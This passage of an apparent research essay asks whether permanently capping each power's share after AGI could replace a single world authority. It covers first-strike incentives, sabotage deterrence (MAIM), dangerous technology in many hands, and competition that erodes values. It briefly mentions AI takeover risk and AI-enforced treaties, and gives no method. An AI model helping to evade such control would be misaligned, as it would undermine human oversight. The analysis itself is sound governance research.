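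Enforcing a cap could also lead to war. If a power exceeds its share and the others order it to dismantle data centres, complying makes it weaker in every later dispute, and it may fear that more demands will follow. Powell analyses bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. He finds that concessions need not lead to war if each shifts the balance only slightly, but that a large shift can. So the enforcers of a cap should prefer early, gradual cuts to a single ultimatum, though they may not have time for this if a breakout is near.

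A cap can thus prevent wars when governments trust it and provoke them when they don't. Inspections therefore matter more than the exact percentage, since a 40 per cent cap that governments trust could easily be safer than a 20 per cent cap they doubt.

### The advantage of striking first

Powers that remain exactly level might still fight if attacking first helps enough. If a power wins with probability *p* + *f* when it attacks and *p* − *f* when its rival does, Powell shows that peace between patient powers fails if 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the share of the value that war destroys. A power that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, which has the same effect as a sudden shift in power. If war destroys a fifth of the value, two equal powers will fight when attacking first gives more than a 62.5 per cent chance of victory. A cap on shares doesn't reduce *f*, which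 depends on the weapons and on how well each side can protect itself.

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that AGI would make this advantage decisive. He imagines that AI systems do what their owners tell them and that they spread to more and more owners. Any owner could order its AI to hide, build factories underground or in space, improve itself and prepare an attack. Since such systems could improve very quickly, whoever starts first probably wins. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking even though all would prefer that nobody did. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate because they can punish an attack, but here the losers would be unable to retaliate.

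After discussing the argument with readers, Herd conceded that the world might survive if only a handful of governments had such systems. He added that it would not survive indefinitely unless the AI systems found ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. This concession does little to support a permanent cap, which allows any number of small actors and is meant to last indefinitely.

Herd does not show that attackers would have such an advantage, and nobody can test it yet. He quotes a related analysis by Eli Tyre, in which the danger depends on whether the decisive weapons favour attackers or whoever is more intelligent, and on whether someone can develop them cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks all of this is likely, because attackers can choose the form of attack that suits them best, while defenders have to prepare for every form. But defenders sometimes find a good general answer.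 In the Cold War, nuclear submarines were so hard to locate that a country could retaliate even after a surprise attack on its land-based missiles, which greatly reduced the value of striking first.

Much of Herd's argument also depends on secrecy. If inspectors could verify everyone's share, they would notice hidden factories before the owner was strong enough to win. The remaining danger would be a surprise attack with permitted forces, which the cap would not protect against.

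A would-be conqueror also has to deal with the powers it has not yet attacked. Even if it can defeat any one rival, it may lose to several at once, and its rivals have good reason to combine, since each may be attacked next. Players of strategy games learn to gang up on the leader for this reason, and European states repeatedly formed coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Under a 30 per cent cap, the largest power faces others who together hold at least 70 per cent, so a winning coalition is always possible. Without a cap, one power might eventually outgrow all the others combined.

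But a coalition needs time to form. If the attacker can double its abilities in a week and its rivals need a month to agree on a response, their 70 to 30 advantage may not help them. Some rivals might also hang back, hoping that others will do the fighting. Balancing is also better at preventing conquest than at preventing war, so it is a weaker reply to the objection that permanent caps would lead to war. The coalitions against Napoleon stopped him from ruling Europe, but only after years of fighting and several attempts. Coalitions may also settle into two permanent blocs of nearly equal strength, and neither bloc can then count on outsiders to deter the other.

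### Deterrence by sabotage

If states could stop a rival's dangerous AI project without a full war, they would not have to choose between waiting to be conquered and attacking first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose such an arrangement, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could secretly sabotage the project, then use open cyberattacks if that failed, and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would know that the others could do this, so none would gain by trying for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal partly by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely in any case, and that governments should try to make them stable.

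In a capped world, states could use sabotage to enforce the cap. The cap would in turn provide the agreed line that deterrence needs between what a state may do and what will provoke an attack. Without such a line, a state might cross its rival's limit by accident, or attack a project that was no threat.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points to a serious weakness. Projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, for example through better security. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over a computer project that might not succeed. The threat would not deter anyone if the government seemed unwilling to carry it out, but if it seemed too willing, the rival might strike first.

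An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that deterrence doesn't work at all when the first to build AGI gains almost everything. Each side would then have an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could. This would be a strong argument if a state could finish before its rivals noticed. If they could see the project and reliably disable it, hurrying would only make them sabotage it sooner, so the disagreement is about how easily rivals could detect and disable such projects.

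Most discussion of MAIM is about two superpowers, but a 20 per cent cap guarantees at least five actors. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, any one rival that feels threatened may disable a project. Having more rivals makes a secret breakout harder, because more states are watching. If each rival independently has an even chance of discovering a secret project, a state with one rival escapes notice half the time, while a state with four escapes notice about 6 per cent of the time.

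The same arrangement produces more mistaken attacks. There are two possible combinations of attacker and target among two powers and 20 among five, since each of the five has four possible targets. If each power had a 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly attacking each of the others, again independently, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 2 per cent a year with two powers and 18 per cent with five. Covert sabotage would also be harder to trace with four suspects instead of one, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong state.

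A mistaken act of sabotage need not start a war, particularly if it only delays a project and kills nobody. The powers could also lower the risk by agreeing that no state may attack until a joint inspectorate has confirmed a breach, although this would give a suspected cheat more time to finish. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* likewise treats it as a way to keep nations level until they can sign a treaty enforced by AI systems whose obedience to it everyone can verify. Sabotage might therefore help to start a cap, but a permanent cap would need a steadier means of enforcement.

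## Dangerous technologies in many hands

Even if capped powers never raced or fought, a small group might get hold of a weapon that could kill millions. A cap limits only the strongest actors, so it does little to reduce this danger directly. Whether the world would need a singleton to deal with it depends on how easy such weapons become to make, and on whether several governments can work together to keep small groups from getting them.

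### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't un-invent a technology.

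Nuclear weapons are an example of what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If physicists had discovered in the 1930s that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make one, secrecy would eventually have failed, because scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of 8 billion.

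According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
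- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

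He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few individuals or small groups | Very effective policing inside every state |
| 2a | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Great powers | Control over great powers |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | A great many people who each do a little harm | Rules that bind every state |
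| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Researchers who misjudge the risk | More caution from everyone able to run the experiment |

Type 1 therefore requires controlling small actors, and Type 2a requires controlling great powers. Type 2b usually needs less intrusive policing than Type 1, because emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

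But a Type 1 danger may require control over states as well. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, any state that failed to police its own territory would put everyone at risk, even if it refused out of respect for privacy. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require both preventive policing, which stops attacks before they happen, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. He doesn't claim that these would be worth having overall, since both could go badly wrong.

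Bostrom's argument supports part of the case for a singleton. He notes that one superpower could provide the necessary governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A permanent cap would rule out such dominance. However, he asks only for an authority that can settle the few disputes that might devastate civilisation, and he leaves open whether several powers could set it up together.

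### The arithmetic of access

Suppose each holder of a weapon has a 1 per cent chance of using it in a given decade, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 5 per cent for five holders and 63 per cent for a hundred.

A cap on the largest shares of power doesn't limit how many actors can get the weapon. If making it takes 0.01 per cent of the world's power, up to 10,000 groups could make it without anyone exceeding the cap. A larger number of groups can also offset greater restraint by each one. A thousand groups that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of using the weapon are about as dangerous as a hundred that each have a 1 per cent chance.

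The assumption of independence matters because a hundred holders who would all use the weapon in exactly the same circumstances would be no more likely to start a disaster than one. Great powers all fear retaliation, so the conditions that restrain one may restrain the others too. Small groups with different grievances are probably closer to independent, and threats don't deter people who are willing to die.

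Bostrom expects that reducing the number of people who want to use such weapons would achieve little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number lies somewhere between 1 and 100,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. If a thousand people would use the weapon, there is a 60 per cent chance that they are enough. Halving their number lowers the chance only to 54 per cent.

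This arithmetic doesn't depend on who governs. A singleton with a thousand violent groups in its territory would face the same odds as five capped powers with a thousand between them. The singleton would have an advantage here only if it were better at stopping these groups.

### How quickly AI spreads

AI could increase the number of people able to make dangerous weapons, and its most advanced abilities soon spread beyond the leading companies. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, earlier estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best models overall. It now estimates that they have been on average four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The gap in ability is about as large as that between OpenAI's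 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities. The real lag may be longer if developers tune their models to do well on public tests. The largest models are also harder to run than to download, because they need expensive hardware. Even so, an ability that only a few companies have in January could be available to many other people before the end of the year.

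This delay gives defenders some warning, but perhaps not enough. In December 2020, Britain became the first country to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine that had completed large-scale trials, almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Having better AI than the attackers may not help either. As *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out, even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

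A cap could hold back the leading powers while others catch up, leaving the leaders less time to discover a danger before it spreads. The capped powers could avoid this by agreeing not to release the most dangerous models, since a cap on their power doesn't oblige them to share it with everyone else.

### Does safety require watching everyone?

Seth Herd argued in 2026 that spreading powerful AI widely to prevent concentrated power would end up concentrating it. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but the owner of a sufficiently advanced AI could use it to invent new weapons or build a better AI. Herd doubts that defenders could prepare for every weapon in advance, so someone would have to stop people from making them. This would become harder as computing and manufacturing improved, because a dangerous workshop could be small and might be underground or in space. Inspectors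 would have to watch more and more of what everyone did, until whoever controlled the inspectors held concentrated power.

In the version of such surveillance that Bostrom describes, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 a year per person, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its output. He also argues that governments might have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because someone could explain online how to turn a new scientific result into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to respond. Governments could leave most of the system idle until such a threat appeared, although it might be very useful to a future tyrant.

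The second step of Herd's argument is weaker when applied to a cap. Even if safety requires near-total surveillance, five great powers could each watch their own citizens without any of them exceeding 20 per cent of the world's power. Their citizens would lose a great deal of freedom, and each government would be much harder to overthrow, but no government would rule the others. A permanent cap would also allow powerful AI to be restricted to the great powers. Herd's argument is therefore better as a case against giving everyone such AI than as a case against a cap.

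Herd also suggests, though only as a possibility, how people might share control of the surveillance. AI systems whose workings anyone could check might answer security questions, such as whether a building contains a weapon, while keeping everything else they saw secret. If this worked, several powers could inspect one another without learning much that they could misuse.

### Making attacks harder

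Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to avoid a choice between widespread danger and total surveillance. He proposes defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases and more secure software. If these worked well enough, many people could have powerful AI without endangering everyone else, and the case for concentrating power would be weaker.

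This proposal depends on the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. One of its models concerns software flaws, which an attacker can exploit only if the defender hasn't found them first. If a program has *N* flaws and each side finds *x* of them at random, the attacker can expect *x*(*N* − *x*)/*N* usable flaws. For a program with 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, 9 when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100.

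In their model of a land invasion too, greater investment first helps the attacker to exploit gaps and later helps the defender to close them. Suppose there are ten places to attack, each with room for only one unit of troops per side, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them. If each side has two units, the defender can put only 0.2 at each place. The attacker can put a full unit at each of two places, lose 0.4 at each and get 1.2 units through in total. If each side has five units, the defender can put 0.5 at every place and no attacking troops get through.

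For defence to win in the end, the defender must be able to cover every possible line of attack, and full coverage must be enough to stop an attack. Missile defence probably fails the first condition, because interceptors can miss and get in one another's way. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of success, an attack with a hundred missiles produces about ten hits, and a larger attack produces proportionally more.

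Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest which defences would be most useful. A vaccine against one virus does little to stop an attacker who can design another. Clean air could protect against many airborne diseases, including new ones, so it comes closer to covering every line of attack. But it would have to reach most of the places where people gather, and it wouldn't stop diseases that spread in other ways.

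The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase that advantage. It also notes that work on defensive AI can speed up offensive AI, since the two often need the same abilities.

The prospects for software are better, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an eventual advantage for defenders does little for organisations that don't invest in defence. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several layers of protection before anyone detects them, and finds that a small loss of relative speed can be as harmful as a very large increase in the number of attacks. For example, an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of passing each of five layers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing them all. If faster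 tools raise the chance at each layer to 20 per cent, the overall chance rises to 1 in 3,125, which is as bad as facing about 32 times as many attacks. Defenders can respond by slowing down risky actions, for instance by requiring a person to approve them.

Improving defence only partway could also leave states worse off. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies to deter attacks, and any wars that still happen are long and destructive. A large offensive advantage makes war more likely, but the wars tend to be quicker and smaller. This is a reason for caution about half-measures in conventional defence, but it matters much less for pandemics, where a successful attack might be neither quick nor small.

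Defensive acceleration is therefore a promising way to reduce the danger, but it isn't yet an alternative to policing. If better defences stopped nine attacks in ten, the chance of at least one successful attack in a decade would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent in the earlier example of a hundred holders. That would be a large improvement, but the remaining risk would still be far too high if one success could kill billions.

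### Can several powers police together?

The best historical test of joint policing is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Bostrom counted only nine in 2018, and noted that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. If each country independently had a 1 per cent chance per decade of using its weapons, the chance that at least one would do so in a given decade would be 22 per cent with 25 countries and 9 per cent with nine.

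Some of this success came from physics, since bomb materials are hard to make and large enrichment plants are hard to hide. The rest came largely from politics. Most countries signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for weapons of their own, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes.

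The two superpowers also cooperated during the Cold War. In 1977, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and pressure from several governments helped stop it. Rivals can cooperate like this without much trust, because each is safer if fewer countries have nuclear weapons. Five capped powers would have an even stronger common interest in keeping pandemic weapons away from terrorists.

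Joint policing has not reliably stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The world has survived these failures so far, partly because governments can deter one another. It might not survive even one failure if the weapon were a pathogen held by someone who wanted to die and so would be hard to deter.

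The superpowers were also much better at restraining others than themselves. At the peak in 1986 they had about 70,000 warheads between them, although both knew that a war could destroy them both. The history of non-proliferation is therefore encouraging about Type 1 dangers, where the great powers share an enemy, but it gives little reason for optimism about Type 2a dangers, which come from the great powers themselves.

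Future weapons may also lack an equivalent of enriched uranium. Advanced AI chips come close for now, because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so controlling chips becomes less useful over time. Bostrom similarly thinks researchers should avoid developing ways to enrich uranium with lasers, because they could make bomb material easier to produce. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. Several powers could inspect those companies together, which would be far less intrusive than watching everyone.

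A capped world would have one advantage in setting up such a system. Its powers would already be inspecting one another's data centres and would have some experience of settling disputes about the findings, so they could extend inspections to laboratories and DNA suppliers much faster than rivals who had never let inspectors in.

But one lax power can make joint policing much less effective. Suppose terrorists attempt a hundred attacks in a decade, spread evenly over the territories of five powers. If every power stops 99.9 per cent of the attempts, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If one of the five stops only 90 per cent, the chance rises to 89 per cent, and it would rise further if terrorists moved there to take advantage. A singleton could insist on the same high standard everywhere, but if its standard were low, no other government could do better.

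The other four powers could lend equipment and trained staff to a member that was poor or badly organised. A great power that refused to police its laboratories would be a much harder problem. Under a 20 per cent cap, the others would together have at least four times its strength, but it might have nuclear weapons, and using force against it could start the kind of war they were trying to avoid.

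## Competition that wears away values

Capped powers might avoid war and keep pathogens out of the wrong hands, yet still end up with a future that none of them wanted. If people who give up leisure, art or kindness gain even a slight advantage over people who don't, those things may become rarer with every generation. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI, gave the name "value erosion" to this loss of what people care about when competition rewards those who give it up.

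The spread of farming may be the oldest large example of such competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that farmland feeds more people than hunting ground of the same size, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases, yet after some thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, though nobody had decided this. Assadi calls such a future evolutionary, meaning that competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. An evolutionary future needn't be bad, and few people today would go back to foraging, but the foragers had good reason to resist farming.

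Countries today seem free of competitive pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for instance, although nuclear power is generally safer, and they survive despite the disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons why this slack may not last. First, most people now live far above subsistence, but if there is a limit to the wealth that anyone can extract from a given stock of resources, a growing population could eventually use up the surplus. Second, technology now changes so fast that no way of life has time to drive out the others before conditions change again. If invention slows down, the most competitive ways of life will have time to do so.

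### A frontier that favours speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what such selection might do among the stars. In his model, colonists travel in craft called seeds to oases, which are places with resources, such as star systems. A colony grows for a while and then launches seeds to new oases. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place they haven't reached. Colonies may want different things, and the process goes on for a very long time.

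Suppose one seed in a hundred survives the journey. A colony that waits until it can launch a thousand seeds will found ten daughter colonies on average. A colony that leaves as soon as it can launch a hundred will found only one on average, but its descendants set off earlier each time, so they pull ahead and reach the empty oases first. Whenever colonies at the front average more than one surviving daughter, some could leave a little sooner, have fewer daughters and get ahead of the rest. So at a stable frontier, each colony averages exactly one surviving daughter, and nearly everything it made has gone into seeds that died on the way.

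The colonies still at the frontier after many generations will be those that valued staying there above everything else. Colonies that fall behind inherit the same values, so they try to catch up with the frontier instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

Hanson wrote the paper mainly to ask whether colonists could have passed our solar system without leaving obvious traces. He acknowledged that his model omits slower waves of settlers with other values, who might follow the first and use what it left. It also omits ways colonies might enforce property rights or otherwise coordinate. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that Hanson's result depends on short journeys, which produce many generations for selection to act on. Settlers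 who travelled very long distances in one go would need few generations and limited resources, so competition among them might lead to different strategies.

In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on any larger scale. A civilisation that agreed on rules for settling space before anyone left could avoid a destructive race for resources.

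### Minds that don't pay their way

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how something similar could happen on Earth. His first scenario begins with uploads, which are software copies of human minds. An upload could save money by hiring a specialised program for arithmetic, another for language and eventually others for most of its thinking. Programs that fit a common standard would work together more easily, so they would gradually replace the idiosyncratic parts of human minds. The result might be a highly sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious, because consciousness wasn't profitable.

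In Bostrom's second scenario the workers may still be conscious, but they do nothing except work. People put much effort into music, jokes, sport and conversation. Some of these habits may have evolved because they show off abilities that are hard to fake. If so, competition once supported them. But minds that could inspect one another directly, or hire an auditor to do it, would not need to dance well to prove that they were healthy and clever.

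Even a very small advantage from giving such things up could add up over time. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 1.9 per cent because it spends a little on enjoyment. After a thousand years the second group has 27 per cent of the total, and after five thousand it has less than 1 per cent. If there were new resources to grow into, its members might be richer than ever but have almost no say in what happens next, which would matter a great deal once the new resources ran out.

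No one knows whether consciousness is a luxury of this kind. If any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without removing abilities that make the mind useful. Bostrom claims only that nothing guarantees such a link. He concludes that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change what evolution rewards, for instance by taxing minds that lack the valuable traits and subsidizing those that have them.

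### Where agreement can't help

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that discussions of competition conflate two problems that have different solutions. One is the negative-sum contest, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Examples include arms races and a race through space between civilisations that would all prefer to slow down. Suppose two of these civilisations can share a galaxy containing 100 units of resources. If both travel slowly, each keeps 50. If each burns 20 units to go faster, neither gains on the other and each ends up with 30. Both would sign a treaty to prevent this if they could trust each other to keep it, and better technology for monitoring and commitment might make that trust easier to establish.

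The harder problem arises when good values are themselves a handicap. Carlsmith separates the work someone does from the values that direct it. For example, a security guard can protect children he doesn't love on behalf of parents who do. Similarly, AI systems could do all the work in an economy and still serve human ends, so human values need not lose out just because people can't compete with machines as workers.

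Good values would be safe from competition if the strategy-stealing assumption held. Under this assumption, a term Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever strategy works for their competitors. For example, a benevolent AI and a rival AI that only wants to make paperclips would both first need energy, computers and weapons. They could therefore behave identically until the end, when one would make happy lives and the other would make paperclips.

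Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with values he calls locust-like, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would get a civilisation to the next 1 per cent faster. The paperclip maker would refuse, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but the locust would do it. Its competitors could copy it only by destroying what they were competing for, and they couldn't persuade it to sign a treaty against waste, because it doesn't regard burning as waste.

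The assumption can also fail without locusts. Carlsmith mentions agents handicapped by refusing to lie or steal, by having to protect fragile human bodies, or by slowing down to reflect on what they are doing. Agents who don't mind what their successors value could also avoid the effort of keeping those values stable. An audience member questioned whether such handicaps would always fall on the good side, since a bad agent may have scruples and weaknesses of its own. Carlsmith agreed that he had made the assumption easy to refute by choosing the most awkward opponent he could think of.

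This is a fair criticism of the example, but a locust could develop gradually. People often want money or power as a means to something else, then come to want it for its own sake. If agents who do this tend to gain ground, selection will favour each small step towards the locust, without anyone designing one. It is unclear how far this process would go. Carlsmith also notes that competitive strength has no single scale (a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land), so the most ruthless agent may not win everywhere.

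Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, so they might well be conscious, and they might cooperate and keep discovering things. He still finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible, and he thinks that is reason enough not to simply allow it. The classic remedy is to stop locust-like agents from existing, or from growing large enough to threaten everyone else. He finds this frightening too, since it could require enforced limits on reproduction, on technology or on who may leave the solar system.

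### What a ceiling stops

A permanent cap is partly a remedy of this second kind. Under a 30 per cent ceiling, a single locust-like power could use up its own 30 per cent but would have to leave the other 70 alone, whereas without a cap it might take everything. It might even accept the limit if fighting would slow it down more than conquest would help it, for the same reason that ordinary states prefer a settlement to a war.

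But a ceiling on each actor's share does not stop several locusts from gaining a larger share together. Suppose there are a hundred actors with 1 per cent each, and ten of them care only about growth. If those ten grow by 3 per cent a year and the other ninety by 2 per cent, the ten will together hold about 94 per cent of everything after 500 years. Each of the ten will still hold less than 10 per cent, so a 30 per cent ceiling would never restrict them.

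A cap can do much better if the actors are few and no new ones can join. With four powers under a 30 per cent ceiling, any three can hold at most 90 per cent between them, so the fourth can't fall below 10. In general, with *n* powers and a maximum share of *s*, none can fall below 1 − (*n* − 1)*s*, as long as this number is positive. Five powers under a 20 per cent ceiling would each have exactly 20 per cent for ever. A power with a guaranteed share could safely let its citizens play music or take holidays, because a rival that gave these up couldn't use the advantage to overtake it.

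This protection disappears if a fifth power joins the four under a 30 per cent ceiling. Each power's guaranteed minimum then falls to zero, because the other four could hold everything. A locust would have little objection to creating new powers. Someone who wants to rule the world loses by splitting an empire into independent parts, but an agent that only wants more of its own kind to exist can set its offspring free and let each grow until it reaches the ceiling. To prevent this, the cap would need a rule against creating new actors, or would have to count an actor's independent offspring towards its own share.

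Space makes both rules harder to apply. A colony a thousand light years away would be independent in practice, since any order from home would take a thousand years to arrive. Even if everyone obeyed the cap, the inspectors' figures for actors that far apart would be centuries out of date. The capped powers would therefore have to settle most questions before launch, by dividing up the unclaimed oases and checking what each craft would do when it arrived. Such an agreement would address the cause of the race in Hanson's model, where colonies compete only for places that nobody owns yet.

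Selection would also continue inside each power. Companies, cities and individual minds could keep competing under a cap that applied only to their government, and Bostrom's outsourcing scenario could happen separately in each capped power. A government with a secure share could restrain this competition without endangering its position, but it would have to want to, and it would have to notice the change before its own decision-makers had changed too.

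### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi's model gives a way to compare a cap with a world government. He argues that an evolutionary future is hard to avoid unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. A world government can forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
2. Several actors can coordinate strongly enough to prevent such practices together.
3. Defence has such a strong advantage over attack that a community can ignore its competitors and survive.

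If none of these conditions holds, competition decides. The chance of an evolutionary future must then be at least as large as the chance that all three are absent:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defence, given neither).

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 70, 60 and 50 per cent. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21 per cent. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the minimum falls to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 17 per cent. These figures are minimums because a condition can hold without preventing an evolutionary future. For example, a world government could allow competition or even encourage it.

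Leaving extinction aside, a permanent cap raises the first number to 100 per cent, since no government may dominate the world, and the minimum rises from 21 per cent to 30. But the cap should also lower the second number, the chance that the powers fail to coordinate on other matters. Powers that have measured, verified and obeyed a limit on their own strength have already coordinated better than states ever have. If this experience cuts the chance of failure from 60 per cent to 40, the minimum falls to 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, slightly below the original 21. If it cuts the chance only to 42 per cent, the minimum stays at 21.

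How much the cap would help depends on which of Carlsmith's two problems the powers face. They would all gain from a treaty against wasteful races. A treaty against replacing conscious workers with unconscious ones would be much harder to agree on, because some governments might not care about consciousness and others might disagree about which machines have it. If states obey a cap, that shows they can restrain themselves for their own safety, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so to protect someone else's values.

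Assadi is more hopeful about coordination than this suggests, though he doesn't count on it. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered places and moving along by one place each day. They policed the scheme themselves, without a state to enforce it. States might one day police their own treaties in a similar way, with deposits that they forfeit if they break a treaty or with jointly built robots that enforce its terms. But it is hard to trust something a rival has helped to build. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest but gave false results, and the winning program could pass off an object containing very little bomb material as a warhead.

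It can also be hard to tell coordination from government. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation. A cap would forbid a world government with an overwhelming army of its own, but it might permit a confederation whose members keep their forces and lend them to enforce a few common rules.

### Distance and patience

Assadi's third condition, strong defence, can still be met under a cap, and some people think that space will provide it. In a faint precedent on Earth, foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans could live as they liked before ships could cross the open ocean, because no farmers could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. One reader of Carlsmith's talk gave defence about an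 80 per cent chance of having the advantage in space, and so estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value.

That estimate seems too precise for a kind of war nobody has fought, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about it. The same reader also raised a danger that borders would not stop. If it is possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it reached, then an agent with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone.

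Defence also protects only what a civilisation already holds. Suppose a careful civilisation leaves home a hundred years before a locust-like one and travels at 99 per cent of its speed. If both move at close to the speed of light, the locusts catch up about 9,900 years after setting out, about 9,900 light years from home. Strong defence would let the careful civilisation keep everything inside that distance, but the locusts would reach everything beyond it first, including most of our own galaxy. The careful civilisation would therefore keep a good deal of value but lose most of what was available, unless the powers had agreed beforehand on who could settle where.

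An agent that cares about art could also postpone it, competing as hard as everyone else until it was safe to spend its gains on art. In the example of the hundred actors, the ninety could match the other ten's growth of 3 per cent a year and still hold 90 per cent of everything after 500 years. This is a good strategy against rivals who only want resources for later.

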